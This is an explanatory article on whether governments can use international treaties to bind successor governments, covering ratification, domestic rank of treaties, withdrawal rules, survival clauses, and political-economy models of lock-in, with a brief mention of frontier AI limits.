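# Can governments use international treaties to lock in policies against later domestic reversal?

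## What does it mean to lock in a policy by treaty?

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Governments mostly join treaties to get something from other states, such as lower tariffs or fewer weapons. They may also join to lock in a policy of their own, which means making it harder for a later government to reverse, whether that government takes office by election or by force.

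Suppose a government bans a pesticide that farmers use heavily and that washes into a river flowing on through two neighbouring countries. An election is eight months away, the government is polling badly, and the opposition has promised farmers that it will lift the ban. The ban is an ordinary statute, so a new majority could repeal it within weeks. Before the election, the government joins a treaty that requires every member country to ban the pesticide.

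Suppose a government bans a practice by statute, commits to the ban in a treaty with neighbouring countries, and then loses an election to opponents of the ban. The new government can still repeal the statute, but doing so now breaches the treaty. It can leave the statute in place and stop enforcing it, which is also a breach, though outsiders may take longer to notice. Or it can withdraw from the treaty, wait for the withdrawal to take effect, and then repeal. Each option has a drawback that repeal would not have had without the treaty: a dispute with the neighbours, some loss of trust in the country's other promises, or months of delay in which supporters of the ban can organise. If the new government decides that repeal is not worth the trouble, the treaty has locked the policy in. If it repeals the ban anyway, the attempt at lock-in was real but failed.

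The same question now arises for artificial intelligence. A limit on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) would have to outlast the government that adopted it, and an ordinary statute cannot guarantee that. A treaty might hold both later domestic governments and rival states to the limit, or it might do neither.

### From signature to withdrawal

How far an international agreement can constrain a later government depends first on whether it is a treaty. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, the parties to a treaty must intend to create legal rights and duties, and they must be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties. The agreement must also be in writing and governed by international law. Its title does not determine whether it is a treaty. The 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on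 Hong Kong is a treaty, whereas the 1992 Rio Declaration only records aspirations. A later government that abandons a declaration like Rio may be embarrassed, but it does not breach a treaty obligation.

Signing a treaty often creates only a limited obligation. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that when a treaty requires ratification, a signature does not yet establish the state's consent to be bound. The signatory must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Even this duty ends once the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party, under Article 18 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which contains the general rules on making and ending treaties. If a government signs such a treaty but loses office before ratifying it, its opponents can therefore easily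 abandon it.

Ratification is the act by which a state consents internationally to be bound by a treaty. A state that joins after others have negotiated and signed the treaty can accede instead, with the same legal effect. Countries differ widely in whose approval they require at home. Ginsburg, in *Locking in Democracy*, a study of how constitutions treat international law, notes that the Saudi executive can make treaties alone, that an American president needs two thirds of the Senate, and that 50,000 Swiss citizens can request a referendum on certain treaties. With eight months left, the pesticide government might be able to ratify under some countries' rules but not under others.

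The treaty must then enter into force, which happens in the way it specifies or, if it specifies none, once every negotiating state has consented to be bound. This can take years. States concluded the Vienna Convention itself in May 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980. Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith (Article 26) and may not use their domestic law to justify failing to do so (Article 27).

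Whether a treaty applies in domestic law is a separate question, and it may be the more important one for lock-in. Lawyers distinguish monist systems, in which international and domestic law form a single legal order, from dualist systems, in which a treaty has domestic effect only after the state transposes it into its own law. Most of the constitutions that Ginsburg describes mix the two. In the Netherlands, a statute that conflicts with a treaty is inapplicable, so a court might refuse to give effect to a law permitting the pesticide. In Germany, treaties rank equally with statutes, and the later of the two prevails. Similarly, in the United States, an ordinary majority in both houses, with the president's assent, can override a treaty that needed two thirds of the Senate to pass. If a new government in Germany or the United States repealed the policy, it would breach international law,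 but the repeal would still be valid domestically.

Withdrawal, also called denunciation, is a state's formal exit from a treaty. A state can withdraw under the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all the parties, and once the withdrawal takes effect, the state no longer has to carry out the treaty. By Ginsburg's count, most national constitutions do not mention exit.

### Why governments join

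In the pesticide case, the government could have had several reasons for joining the treaty, and an observer who knew only the ratification date could not tell which ones it had.

A government may join a treaty that bans crop spraying because it wants to clean up a river. A ban at home does little if farmers upstream in another country keep spraying, so the government accepts a constraint in exchange for the same constraint on its neighbours. Much international cooperation works this way. Moravcsik (2000) points out in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* that institutions for trade, money, the environment and security mainly regulate the effects that societies have on one another across borders, while human rights institutions hold governments to account for purely internal conduct. When a treaty concerns only what a state does to its own people, a wish to change the neighbours' behaviour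 is a weaker explanation for joining, and a wish to bind successors is easier to detect.

The government may instead have joined to signal to others what kind of government it is. Foreign supermarkets, for example, might want reassurance about the country's vegetables. Ginsburg explains that ratification can provide this because outsiders cannot directly observe how serious a politician is, but they can see the politician use scarce political capital to get an agreement through parliament. Kiesow Cortez, in *Domestic Institutions and the Political Economy of International Agreements*, adds domestic constituents and investors to the audience. Such a signal can succeed even if the treaty never restrains anybody. The supermarkets may sign their contracts in the week of ratification, and a withdrawal three years later would not undo the sales.

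Alternatively, a government may want to bind its successors. As Ginsburg notes, this kind of commitment can rest simply on the adverse consequences of a later violation, so nobody needs to learn whether the government is sincere. Moravcsik takes the idea from research on domestic institutions, particularly that of Terry Moe, who argued that politicians must always reckon with the possibility that opponents will gain the authority they themselves hold today. Governments facing this prospect set up courts, central banks and agencies that the next government cannot easily direct. A treaty extends the tactic by placing part of the arrangement outside the control of any domestic actor.

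Such an arrangement is a commitment device, meaning that it removes or penalises in advance a choice that someone may want to make later. Ginsburg identifies several ways an international commitment can do this. Outside monitors can produce information that voters and interest groups would otherwise lack, which matters if the new government quietly stops inspecting farms. Other states can retaliate, or trust the violator less. A government can also hand the decision to an international body. One of his examples is South Tyrol, a German-speaking region that passed from Austria-Hungary to Italy after the First World War. In a 1946 accord with Austria, Italy promised the region equality and autonomy. Austria kept the right to complain on the inhabitants' behalf to the United Nations and the International Court of Justice, and used that right in 1960 to complain to the General Assembly. Ginsburg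 thinks the accord made the autonomy more durable than a statute or even a constitutional provision would have, but the example alone doesn't show whether the autonomy would have failed without it.

Governments also join treaties because stronger states pressure them, or because other governments and campaigners persuade them that joining is right. Moravcsik treats coercion and persuasion as the main alternatives to the lock-in explanation of human rights treaties, and anyone studying governments' motives has to consider both.

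### Binding oneself and binding opponents

Writers on commitment devices usually begin with the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens but knows that their song will make him steer towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know whether to trust the Ulysses who ordered the ropes or the one who later begs for release.

In the story, the man who imposes the constraint is also the man bound by it. The philosopher Jon Elster examined this kind of self-binding in an earlier book, also titled *Ulysses Unbound*. In its first chapter, *Ulysses Revisited*, he explains that people restrict their own freedom to guard against passion, changes in their preferences, and time inconsistency. They remove options, make them less attractive, delay them, or keep themselves from knowing they exist. A treaty with penalties and a notice period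 mainly makes reversal less attractive and delays it.

Time inconsistency is a conflict between the policy a government wants followed in future and the policy that the government in office at that time will choose. It can arise without any change of government, and monetary policy is the standard example. Drawing on economic work from the 1970s and 1980s, Kiesow Cortez describes a government that prefers low inflation and announces a policy to match. Once people have made plans on that basis, the government has a reason to loosen monetary policy, since this creates jobs and wins votes. People foresee this and do not believe the announcement, so inflationary pressure builds from the start. The government is worse off than if it had been unable to loosen, and many governments have responded by handing monetary policy to an independent central bank. Kiesow Cortez applies similar reasoning to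 treaties. A politician who expects to be unable to resist demands from a narrow group, such as farmers in a marginal district, may use an international agreement to rule out the concession.

The pesticide government, by contrast, expects to lose power rather than to weaken in its resolve. Elster moved towards the view that this situation is more usual in politics. In the preface to his book, Elster (2000) quotes the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him that people in politics "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds the remark too stark, but closer to the truth than his own earlier account of constitution-making as self-binding. He adds that Ulysses also constrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

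A government that fears its own weakness has reason to join a treaty even if it is certain to stay in office, while a government that fears its opponents has most reason to join when it may soon lose power. The case for obeying the commitment also differs, because the new government in the example never agreed to it and may have won an election by promising to end it. A treaty obligation falls on the state, so a government cannot bind its opponents without also binding itself for as long as it remains in power. This loss of freedom is the sovereignty cost, and Moravcsik expects governments to accept it only where the reduction in political uncertainty is worth more to them.

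### Two tests: motive and effect

Whether governments join treaties to bind their successors is a separate question from whether the treaties do bind them. A government can try to lock in a policy and fail, or it can join a treaty only to influence its neighbours and still end up protecting the policy from a hostile successor at home years later.

If governments join treaties to lock in their policies, those facing more political uncertainty, meaning a higher chance that power will pass to people who would undo those policies, should join more often and choose stricter terms. A weak treaty is enough for a government that wants to send a signal or gain publicity, but one that wants to restrain its opponents needs a treaty with serious consequences for breaking it. Records of private deliberations can also help reveal motives, since ministers have little reason to say publicly that they expect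 to lose power.

A treaty has an effect if a policy survives a successor government that opposes it more often than it would have without the treaty. This is hard to establish because nobody can observe the same country both inside and outside the treaty at the same time.

Many studies had found that states usually comply with the treaties they sign. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, points out that they may comply because of the legal commitment or because of the same conditions that led them to sign. In the second case, called screening, only states already willing to comply join, so their compliance is weak evidence that the treaty constrains them.

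In a hypothetical example, ten states join the pesticide treaty and ten do not, and an opponent of the ban later comes to power in all twenty. The ban survives in eight of the member states and three of the non-members. The treaty may explain only part of this difference. If the public in the member states had turned against the pesticide long before, the ban might have survived in seven of them without the treaty, which would then have saved one ban rather than five.

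Selection can also run in the opposite direction. If the lock-in account is right about motive, governments join where they expect to lose and where the policy is most at risk. Without the treaty, the ban might have survived in only two of the ten member states. The treaty would then have saved it in six, more than the raw gap suggests. Researchers' conclusions about why governments join should therefore affect how they read the evidence on what happened afterwards.

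Von Stein's remedy is to control for all the sources of selection into a treaty, which she attempted for Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that selection bias is a problem but objected that her statistical method relied on strong assumptions. They also argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain. This seems logically right, since states that were inclined to comply when they joined may still need the treaty to hold them to the policy after a change of government. Evidence of screening therefore does not rule out lock-in, though high compliance among members does not establish it either. Better evidence comes from cases where a government hostile to the policy took over a state that had already joined, particularly if a similar state outside the treaty went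 through the same change.

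## When does a government gain by binding its successors?

A government that joins a treaty to protect a policy must decide whether the protection is worth the loss of sovereignty. The idea grew out of Terry Moe's work on domestic institutions. Moe argued in 1990, in a passage Moravcsik quotes, that political winners use their "temporary hold on public authority" to create institutions that serve their own interests, often doing great harm to the losers. *International Environmental Agreements and Domestic Politics* (Ornati 2016) reviews parallel work in economics, in which governments bind successors who would spend more or spend on different things, for instance by leaving them public debt.

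Moravcsik extended the argument to treaties. Constitutional provisions usually last because opponents need a supermajority to amend them, but treaties generally need only an ordinary majority. The opponents Moravcsik has most in mind, such as military officers, fascists or communists, might also take power without winning a vote. He argues that a treaty can still obstruct them if it gives a court outside the country the power to interpret rights. They cannot simply replace the judges, and a prominent international rule makes a breach obvious, which gives the new rulers' opponents at home and abroad an occasion to resist.

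### Weighing the cost against the risk

In Moravcsik's account, the main loss of sovereignty comes from the risk that the same court will rule against the government that accepted it. Domestic courts pose a similar risk, and he cites the sixty years before the New Deal, when federal judges in the United States obstructed reforms that Congress favoured. The loss is likely to be greater with an international court, because a list of rights common to many countries will fit each country's own law less closely than a national list would. Britain had neither a written bill of rights nor a constitutional court, so both the list and the court procedure were new to it. Moravcsik accepts that resistance on these grounds can be a legitimate defence of national ideals and democratic practice.

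A government gains by joining if the following inequality holds. The inequality illustrates the trade-off between sovereignty cost and political uncertainty, and does not come from Moravcsik's article or any other source.

r · h · V > S

Here r is the chance that a hostile successor takes power, and h is how much the treaty raises the policy's chance of survival if that happens. V is the value the present government places on the policy's survival, and S is the sovereignty cost, in the same units as V.

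Suppose the pesticide government gives its opponents an even chance of winning, so r = 0.5. It believes the treaty would raise the ban's chance of surviving them by 40 percentage points, so h = 0.4. It values survival at 100 and puts the sovereignty cost at 5, perhaps because it could no longer grant farmers an exemption after a bad harvest. The expected gain is 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20, which is more than 5, so the government joins. With the other values unchanged, it would join whenever the chance of a hostile successor was above 12.5 per cent. If its lawyers concluded that the opposition could easily leave the treaty, and h fell to 0.04, the gain would be only 2 and the government would not join.

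In practice, these quantities affect one another. A court that can strike down statutes raises h, but it also raises S, because it can strike down the present government's statutes too. The successors a government fears most may be those a treaty restrains least, so a high r may come with a low h. The inequality leaves out both the government's gains from changes in other states' behaviour and the risk that a rival state cheats. It also treats r as fixed, although joining a treaty shortly before an election might change who wins.

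### Why new democracies should be the keenest

Moravcsik's main prediction follows from this trade-off. Take a treaty that protects democratic rights, and suppose that h is 0.4, V is 100 and S is 5 for every democratic government. In an established democracy, the chance that an authoritarian government takes over might be 2 per cent, which makes the expected gain 0.8, less than S. The government would accept a real risk that judges overturn its laws in return for protection it hardly needs. In a new democracy with a restless army, the chance might be 50 per cent and the expected gain 20, more than S. A dictatorship gains nothing from preserving democratic rights, so V is zero or negative, and its sovereignty cost is high because a court would constantly challenge the way it rules.

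However, support should not keep rising as governments become less secure. Moravcsik notes that a government needs enough freedom of action in the present to bind itself. One that depends on the army or is fighting a civil war may need methods that the treaty forbids. He gives Greece just after the Second World War as an example. If such a government has a 70 per cent chance of being overthrown but a sovereignty cost of 40, its expected gain of 28 is less than that cost. Support should therefore peak among governments that are committed to democracy, able to govern by democratic means, and unsure whether democracy will last.

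Other explanations of human rights treaties predict different leaders. If powerful states impose them, the great powers should lead and weaker states should resist. If committed democrats persuade others to join, the oldest democracies should lead. Moravcsik expects the oldest democracies to prefer declarations and optional clauses, which may help to stabilise their neighbours while leaving the old democracies unbound. He tested these predictions on the negotiations over the European Convention on Human Rights and found that new democracies led.

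His derivation assumes that the sovereignty cost, S, is either the same for all governments or varies randomly, but his own discussion of Britain gives a reason to doubt this. A country with no bill of rights and no constitutional court faces an unusually large adjustment, so its government might oppose a binding court even if it were quite worried about its successors. If old democracies also have distinctive legal traditions, their reluctance could be due to a high S as well as a low r, and the pattern of support alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

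### Successors who share the aim but put it off

In Moravcsik's account, a government binds successors who reject its policy. *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler 2024) shows that a government can also gain by binding successors who share its goals. In the paper's model, every party cares equally about pollution. Each wants emissions to fall in future but finds the cuts too expensive once in office.

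The reason lies in the budget. Cutting emissions costs money, and the party in office decides how to spend whatever money remains. A dollar is therefore worth more to a party when it governs than when its opponents do, and Harstad and Kessler call the difference Δ. It is large when parties have very different spending priorities, so it measures polarisation, though it can also measure corruption. They write p for the probability that today's governing party is in office at a future date, and b for a number that scales the cost of cutting emissions. They combine these in one formula:

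β = [b − (1 − p)Δ] / b

β compares how heavily the governing party weighs the cost of a future cut with how heavily it weighs the same cut today. If b = 1, p = 0.5 and Δ = 0.4, then β = 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The party bears the full cost of a cut made now. It counts only 80 per cent of the cost of a later one, because half the time the money would otherwise have gone to its opponents' projects. It suffers from pollution equally in and out of office, so future cuts look like a better bargain than present ones.

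More frequent turnover lowers p and therefore β. If p is 0.25 rather than 0.5, β falls to 0.7. Greater polarisation raises Δ, which also lowers β. If p is 0.5 and Δ is 0.8, β is 0.6. A party that is certain to stay in office, or does not mind how its opponents spend money, has a β of 1 and no time inconsistency of this kind.

A government with a β of 0.8 would like its successors to cut emissions 1.25 times (1/0.8) as much as they will choose to. Once in office, the successor bears the full cost and makes the smaller cut, but hopes the next government will do more. Harstad and Kessler note that the same logic applies to a green government that fears a less green successor. They add that β can fall below 1 for reasons unrelated to elections, such as people's tendency to put things off.

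### How large a treaty can be

Economists had long struggled to explain why so many countries join environmental treaties. In the standard theory, members agree on the cuts that are best for them as a group, so each must take into account the harm it does to every other member. As more countries join, the required cuts grow. A country that stays out benefits from the others' cuts without making any extra cuts itself. Without time inconsistency, such a treaty can have at most three members before one of them would do better outside it.

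Harstad and Kessler find that the wish to bind successors can raise this limit. They write γ for the harm that a country's emissions do at home and ε for the harm they do to each other country. The spillover ratio is ε/γ, and the number of members, m, must satisfy:

m ≤ 2 + √(1 + (1 − β²)/(ε/γ)²)

For β = 0.8, the term 1 − β² is 0.36. At a spillover ratio of 0.1, dividing this by 0.01 gives 36. The square root of 37 is about 6.1, so the limit is about 8 members. At a ratio of 1, the square root of 1.36 is about 1.2, so the limit is 3, the same as with no time inconsistency. The table gives the limits for other values, rounded down to whole countries.

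| β | Spillover ratio 0.1 | Ratio 0.2 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

At a ratio of 1, no amount of turnover or polarisation would enlarge the treaty. Even if β fell almost to zero, the formula would give about 3.4, which still means three countries. A treaty mainly requires cuts that each government already wants its successors to make when most of the harm stays at home, but when the harm falls equally on all countries, most of the cuts benefit others and the incentive to stay out dominates. Harstad and Kessler assign climate change a ratio of 1, so under their assumptions the wish to bind successors does not enlarge a climate treaty of this kind. It would not enlarge one on frontier AI either if the harms spread as evenly.

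The limit applies only to treaties whose obligations grow as more countries join. Many treaties instead set a fixed obligation. The Ramsar Convention on Wetlands, which came into force in 1975 and now has 172 parties, requires each new member to designate at least one protected wetland on its own territory, regardless of how many other countries have joined. Under the standard theory, no country would join such a treaty, because joining does not make any other country do more.

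With time inconsistency, governments may join simply to commit their successors. Harstad and Kessler show that every country will join a treaty that requires a fixed increase in cuts, as long as the increase above what governments would otherwise do is no more than:

2(1 − β)/β

When β is 0.8, the limit is a 50 per cent increase. The government's ideal increase is 25 per cent. Its gain shrinks as the increase rises above that, and at 50 per cent it is indifferent between joining and staying out. If β is 1, the limit is zero and no government joins.

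The spillover ratio does not appear in this formula, so the wish to bind successors can lead every country to join a fixed-duty treaty even on a global problem, where the harm spreads evenly. But the treaty may achieve little. Among ten countries with a β of 0.8 and a spillover ratio of 1, governments would accept a fixed duty of at most 1.5 times the cuts they make on their own, whereas 12.5 times would be best for all of them together.

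The Ramsar Convention fits this account but is weak evidence for it, because governments may join for the support and resources it offers members or for the good publicity.

### Why other parties help

Harstad and Kessler show that if a government could commit its successors without involving other countries, the extra reason to join a treaty would disappear. Treaties with growing demands would again be limited to three members, and no country would join a fixed-duty treaty. Their explanation for large treaties therefore assumes that governments find it hard to bind their successors at home. Where a constitutional amendment or an independent agency would protect the policy well enough, h in the inequality above is small because the treaty adds little.

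They offer a reason why a purely domestic commitment tends to fail. Suppose a government promises to limit pollution and declares that the country will abandon the limit for good if any government breaks the promise. The threat is meant to deter a successor that would rather cheat once and have the limit restored afterwards. But if a successor does cheat, the next government has no reason to carry out the threat. It would rather ignore the breach and make a new promise, and it needs nobody's agreement to do so. Every government can foresee this, so the threat deters nobody.

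Other parties can change the result because the offending state can no longer excuse its own breach. They may respond in a way that hurts the offender more than it hurts them, or restore cooperation only on terms that leave the offender no better off. But they must care enough to respond. The wish to bind successors adds the most members where the spillover ratio is low, which is also where a breach harms the other members least, so they may have little reason to enforce the treaty. Moravcsik's mechanism is less exposed to this problem because it relies partly on domestic opponents, who suffer from the breach directly.

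Harstad and Kessler also ask when members would keep their promises if the only penalty were that the others might stop cooperating. They find that moderate time inconsistency helps, because a government then has more to lose if the treaty collapses and its successors go back to acting as they would without it. Severe time inconsistency has the opposite effect, because the penalty comes later and a government that cares little about the future will break the treaty anyway. In their numerical illustration, governments discount each future period by a further 10 per cent, there is a 50 per cent chance that the others stop cooperating after a breach, and the spillover ratio is 0.1. With these values, no treaty holds if β is 1. If β is 0.8, up to 13 members would comply, but only 8 countries would be willing to join. If β is 0.2, 11 countries would be willing to join, but only 7 would comply.

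For fixed-duty treaties, they argue that compliance is self-enforcing, since a government that withdraws loses the hold on its successors that made it join. This argument covers only withdrawals that take effect later. A government that could ignore the duty this year and still leave it in place for its successors would have a strong incentive to do so. Their results also depend on the duties beginning in the period after a government joins, so that the government that signs bears none of the burden. If the duties applied at once, fewer countries would join.

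The model also assumes that all countries are alike and that p does not depend on the treaty. The argument can still hold if countries differ in β, and Harstad and Kessler expect the countries with the lowest β to join a fixed-duty treaty first. The assumption about p matters more, because politicians negotiate treaties with elections in mind.

### When the treaty affects the election

In Ornati's model, a government chooses how firmly to commit the country to an environmental agreement, and that choice can affect its chance of re-election. If the election odds were fixed, a green government would commit fully to constrain its rival, and a less green government would not commit at all. Once voters respond to the commitment, both may do the opposite. When enough voters care about the environment, the less green party can win some of them over by joining, because those voters no longer need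 to fear what it would do in office. A green party that locks in its policy gives the same voters less reason to keep it in power, so it may choose a looser commitment than it otherwise would.

Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, take this further by letting the government choose the penalty for breaking a treaty. A green party and a brown party, which is less willing to pay for environmental policy, compete for a voter whose views lie between theirs. Suppose that complying with a treaty costs the green party 2, the voter 4 and the brown party 6. Both parties will comply if the penalty is above 6, and neither will if it is below 2, so in either case the treaty gives the voter no reason to prefer one party.

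A green government can gain votes by setting the penalty slightly below 6. The green party would then comply, a loss of 4 for the voter, while the brown party would break the treaty and incur a penalty of nearly 6, so the voter prefers the green party. A brown government can gain votes by setting the penalty slightly above 2. The green party would still comply, with the same loss for the voter, while the brown party would break the treaty and incur a penalty of only slightly more than 2. If holding office is valuable enough, governments of both kinds choose a treaty that only the green party would honour. They would not do this if they cared only about policy.

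This is the reverse of lock-in, since the government deliberately leaves the policy's survival to the election. The two accounts therefore predict different penalties. A government that fears losing power and wants to protect its policy should seek severe penalties, whereas one that wants to use the treaty to win the election should avoid penalties severe enough to bind both parties. Battaglini and Harstad point out that most environmental agreements lack effective enforcement, which fits their model but also fits simpler explanations, such as states refusing to accept penalties that might one day fall on them. Their argument assumes that voters understand what each party would do under the treaty, and it is weaker where other issues decide the election. The basic version also assumes that a foreign government will reliably impose the agreed penalty. However, Battaglini and Harstad show that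 weak treaties can arise without any penalty if the treaty includes investment in green technology, because a government can choose a level of investment that makes compliance worthwhile only for the green party.

*Shaming Paris* (Melnick and Smith 2025) studies both motives under the 2015 Paris Agreement, which lets each country set its own emissions target and has no formal penalty for missing it. In the model, missing the target damages a government's reputation, so a government will meet a target more ambitious than it would prefer only if complying is less burdensome than the embarrassment of failing.

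Suppose the green party's ideal cut is 1 and the brown party's is 0.5. If missing the target carries a reputational cost of 0.09, in the model's units, the most ambitious target that a brown government would meet is 0.8. A green government that cares only about policy will therefore set the target at 0.8, and a brown successor will cut more than it wants to. A target of 0.9 would protect less, because a brown government would ignore it and return to 0.5. The green party could secure its full ideal only if the reputational cost were at least 0.25. A brown government cannot use a target to hold back a green successor, because a target sets a minimum and the green party is happy to exceed it.

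The result changes if the parties care only about winning. A brown government may then announce an extremely ambitious target. If the reputational penalty for missing a target is 0.5, a green government would meet a target as high as 2, twice its own ideal, while a brown government would ignore that target and accept the penalty. Voters who dislike the expense of meeting the target therefore have a reason to elect the brown party. An observer who saw only the target might mistake it for an unusually strong attempt at lock-in.

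Melnick and Smith derive these results from extreme cases, in which parties care only about policy or only about office, and other countries can see exactly whether each government has met its target. Real governments have mixed motives, and a party indifferent to its reputation abroad would not be constrained. Their British example also shows that the hostile successor can be hard to identify. Boris Johnson's Conservative government pledged in December 2020 to cut emissions by at least 68 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. Less than three years later, Rishi Sunak, also a Conservative, announced delays to the ban on new petrol and diesel cars and the phase-out of gas boilers.

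In all these models, a government can commit the country before it faces the voters. In Spycher's (2024) *Elections and Political Polarisation*, one government negotiates a treaty and the winner of the next election decides whether to ratify it. She cites the Kyoto Protocol, which the Clinton administration helped to negotiate and President George W. Bush chose not to ratify. Harstad and Kessler summarise an earlier paper of hers that described a "treaty as a trap", in which a brown government negotiates an unpopular agreement that only a green successor would ratify, to give voters a reason to re-elect the brown government. The tactic works only if voters dislike the treaty and expect the green party to ratify it. If the brown government loses anyway, its opponents can ratify an agreement it never wanted.

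In the 2024 paper, a government may also negotiate a treaty that both parties would ratify. This is easier for a brown government, because the green party will accept most of what it proposes. A green government can get a brown successor to ratify only when the parties' positions are close, and otherwise it has to scale back its ambitions. Polarisation therefore has the opposite effect to the one in Harstad and Kessler's model, where it makes governments more willing to join. Harstad and Kessler define polarisation as disagreement over how to spend money, while Spycher defines it as distance from the median voter on the environment itself. The models also differ on who makes the final decision. A government that can ratify before it leaves office can try to bind a hostile successor, but one that leaves ratification until after the election needs that successor's consent.

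## What makes a treaty hard for a later government to leave?

If the government that banned the pesticide ratifies its treaty before losing the election, how well the treaty protects the ban depends on who would punish the new government for lifting it, how soon they would act, and whether the new government could bypass them.

### Courts and the rank of treaties

Domestic courts can act soonest, because opponents of a repeal could sue in the week it takes effect. But judges can set the repeal aside only where treaties outrank statutes, as in the Netherlands. Ginsburg examined 181 constitutions, nearly all of those then in force, and found that 27 per cent gave treaties this rank. The share was 50 per cent for constitutions written during a transition between autocracy and democracy, 17 per cent for those of established democracies, and 14 per cent for those of autocracies. Transitional constitutions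 also gave an average of 2.8 bodies a say in making treaties, compared with 1.6 in established democracies and 1.9 in autocracies.

These figures fit the prediction that new democracies are the most eager to bind their successors. Ginsburg also mentions that countries that wrote constitutions in the late twentieth century may just have followed a fashion, and his figures cannot rule this out.

A treaty's high rank in domestic law does not guarantee that it will bind a later government. That government can amend the constitution if the rules make that easy, intimidate judges, or change the courts' jurisdiction. It can also leave the treaty lawfully, after which the courts have no treaty to apply. However, if an earlier parliament copied the treaty into a statute, that statute stays in force until parliament repeals it.

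### Notice periods, waiting periods and survival clauses

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a government can leave a treaty as the treaty's terms allow or with every party's consent. If the treaty does not mention withdrawal, Article 56 lets a state leave only if it can show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The state must then give at least twelve months' notice. Helfer (2019) writes in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* that he knows of no international agreement that expressly forbids withdrawal.

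Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances, but its conditions are strict: the parties must not have foreseen the change, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. Hungary invoked this rule after communism fell. Its communist government had agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube, but the new government considered the project environmentally and economically unsound. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that the treaty still bound Hungary, and that it also bound Slovakia, although Czechoslovakia no longer existed. Ginsburg cites the case to show that a treaty can outlast a government, a regime and even a state. But Hungary never built the dam at Nagymaros that the treaty required, so the treaty did not lock in the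 policy even though it remained binding.

Most exits are less dramatic because many treaties contain an exit clause. These clauses can persuade more states to join, even though they may seem to defeat the purpose of a commitment. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) outlines a theory that they insure a state against changes in the outside world or other members leaving, while long notice periods discourage sudden, opportunistic exits.

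Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, compared notice periods across 86 agreements. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, calculates that a period of four months would fall at the 28th percentile of that sample, so roughly seven in ten of the agreements require at least that much notice. Some treaties add a waiting period, during which a new member may not give notice. Helfer reports a later finding by Koremenos that longer notice periods are more common in treaties where the parties are tempted to cheat one another, and longer waiting periods are more common where governments have trouble committing themselves. This suggests that negotiators sometimes design treaties with their own states' future behaviour in mind, though it does not show that the waiting periods work.

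Suppose the pesticide treaty takes effect on ratification, eight months before the election, and members must wait three years before giving one year's notice of withdrawal. The new government could leave no earlier than 48 months after ratification, which is 40 months into its term. If the term lasts four years, the government would have eight months left to repeal the ban without breaching the treaty.

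Delay can also give a government that supports the treaty time to take office. In November 2016 the Gambia gave notice that it would leave the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, which requires a year's notice. President Yahya Jammeh lost an election the following month, and his successor cancelled the withdrawal early in 2017. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke its notice at any time before the withdrawal takes effect.

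A survival clause keeps a treaty's protections in force after a state leaves. Helfer describes investment treaties whose clauses protect existing investors for ten to twenty years after either party terminates. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments, has a twenty-year clause. If the pesticide treaty had a ten-year survival clause, the new government could leave in its fourth year and still owe the same duties through the next two governments' terms. The parties can try to cancel a survival clause by agreement, but one government cannot cancel it alone. The clause is only effective if somebody has a reason to enforce it after the state has left. Foreign investors can bring claims for money, whereas the pesticide treaty would depend on neighbouring governments caring enough about the river to complain.

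### Who may withdraw at home

An American president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate to join a treaty but, in current practice, can withdraw from one unilaterally. Nzelibe (2018), in *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, cites research by the legal scholar Curtis Bradley showing that in the nineteenth century withdrawal was generally assumed to need authorisation from Congress.

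Ginsburg cites *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) for the president's power to end treaties, but the Supreme Court did not settle the question. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress had sued President Jimmy Carter for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan. The Court ordered the case dismissed. Four justices considered the dispute a political question unsuitable for judges, and a fifth thought it premature because Congress as a whole had not confronted the president. Presidents have therefore kept the power largely because neither Congress nor the courts have stopped them.

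In December 2023 the US Congress tried to stop presidents from leaving NATO on their own. A section of that year's defence authorisation act forbids the president to withdraw without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or a separate act of Congress. Nobody has tested the section in court, and a president might not comply with it. In 2020 the first Trump administration began leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which permits observation flights over members' territory, without giving Congress the 120 days' notice that a statute required. The Justice Department argued that the statute was unconstitutional. A president could also do less for NATO without leaving it, since the treaty lets each member decide what help to give an ally under attack.

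US presidents also make many international commitments without a two-thirds Senate vote, through executive agreements that they conclude either on their own authority or with the approval of ordinary majorities in both houses. A president can usually end an agreement that a predecessor made alone as easily as the predecessor made it. If Congress has passed legislation to carry out an agreement, that legislation remains law until Congress repeals it, even if the president withdraws from the agreement. A Senate treaty shows broader support at the outset, but the extra votes add little direct protection if a later president can withdraw unilaterally. They matter more after withdrawal, because a government that wants to rejoin may need the votes of two thirds of the Senate again.

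Other countries limit the executive more tightly. In Britain, ministers planned to give notice of departure from the European Union without a vote in Parliament. In the *Miller* case, the Supreme Court ruled in January 2017 that they needed an Act of Parliament, because leaving would change domestic law and remove rights that people held under it. Parliament passed the Act within eight weeks. The court's reasoning would not apply to a treaty that had no effect on domestic law.

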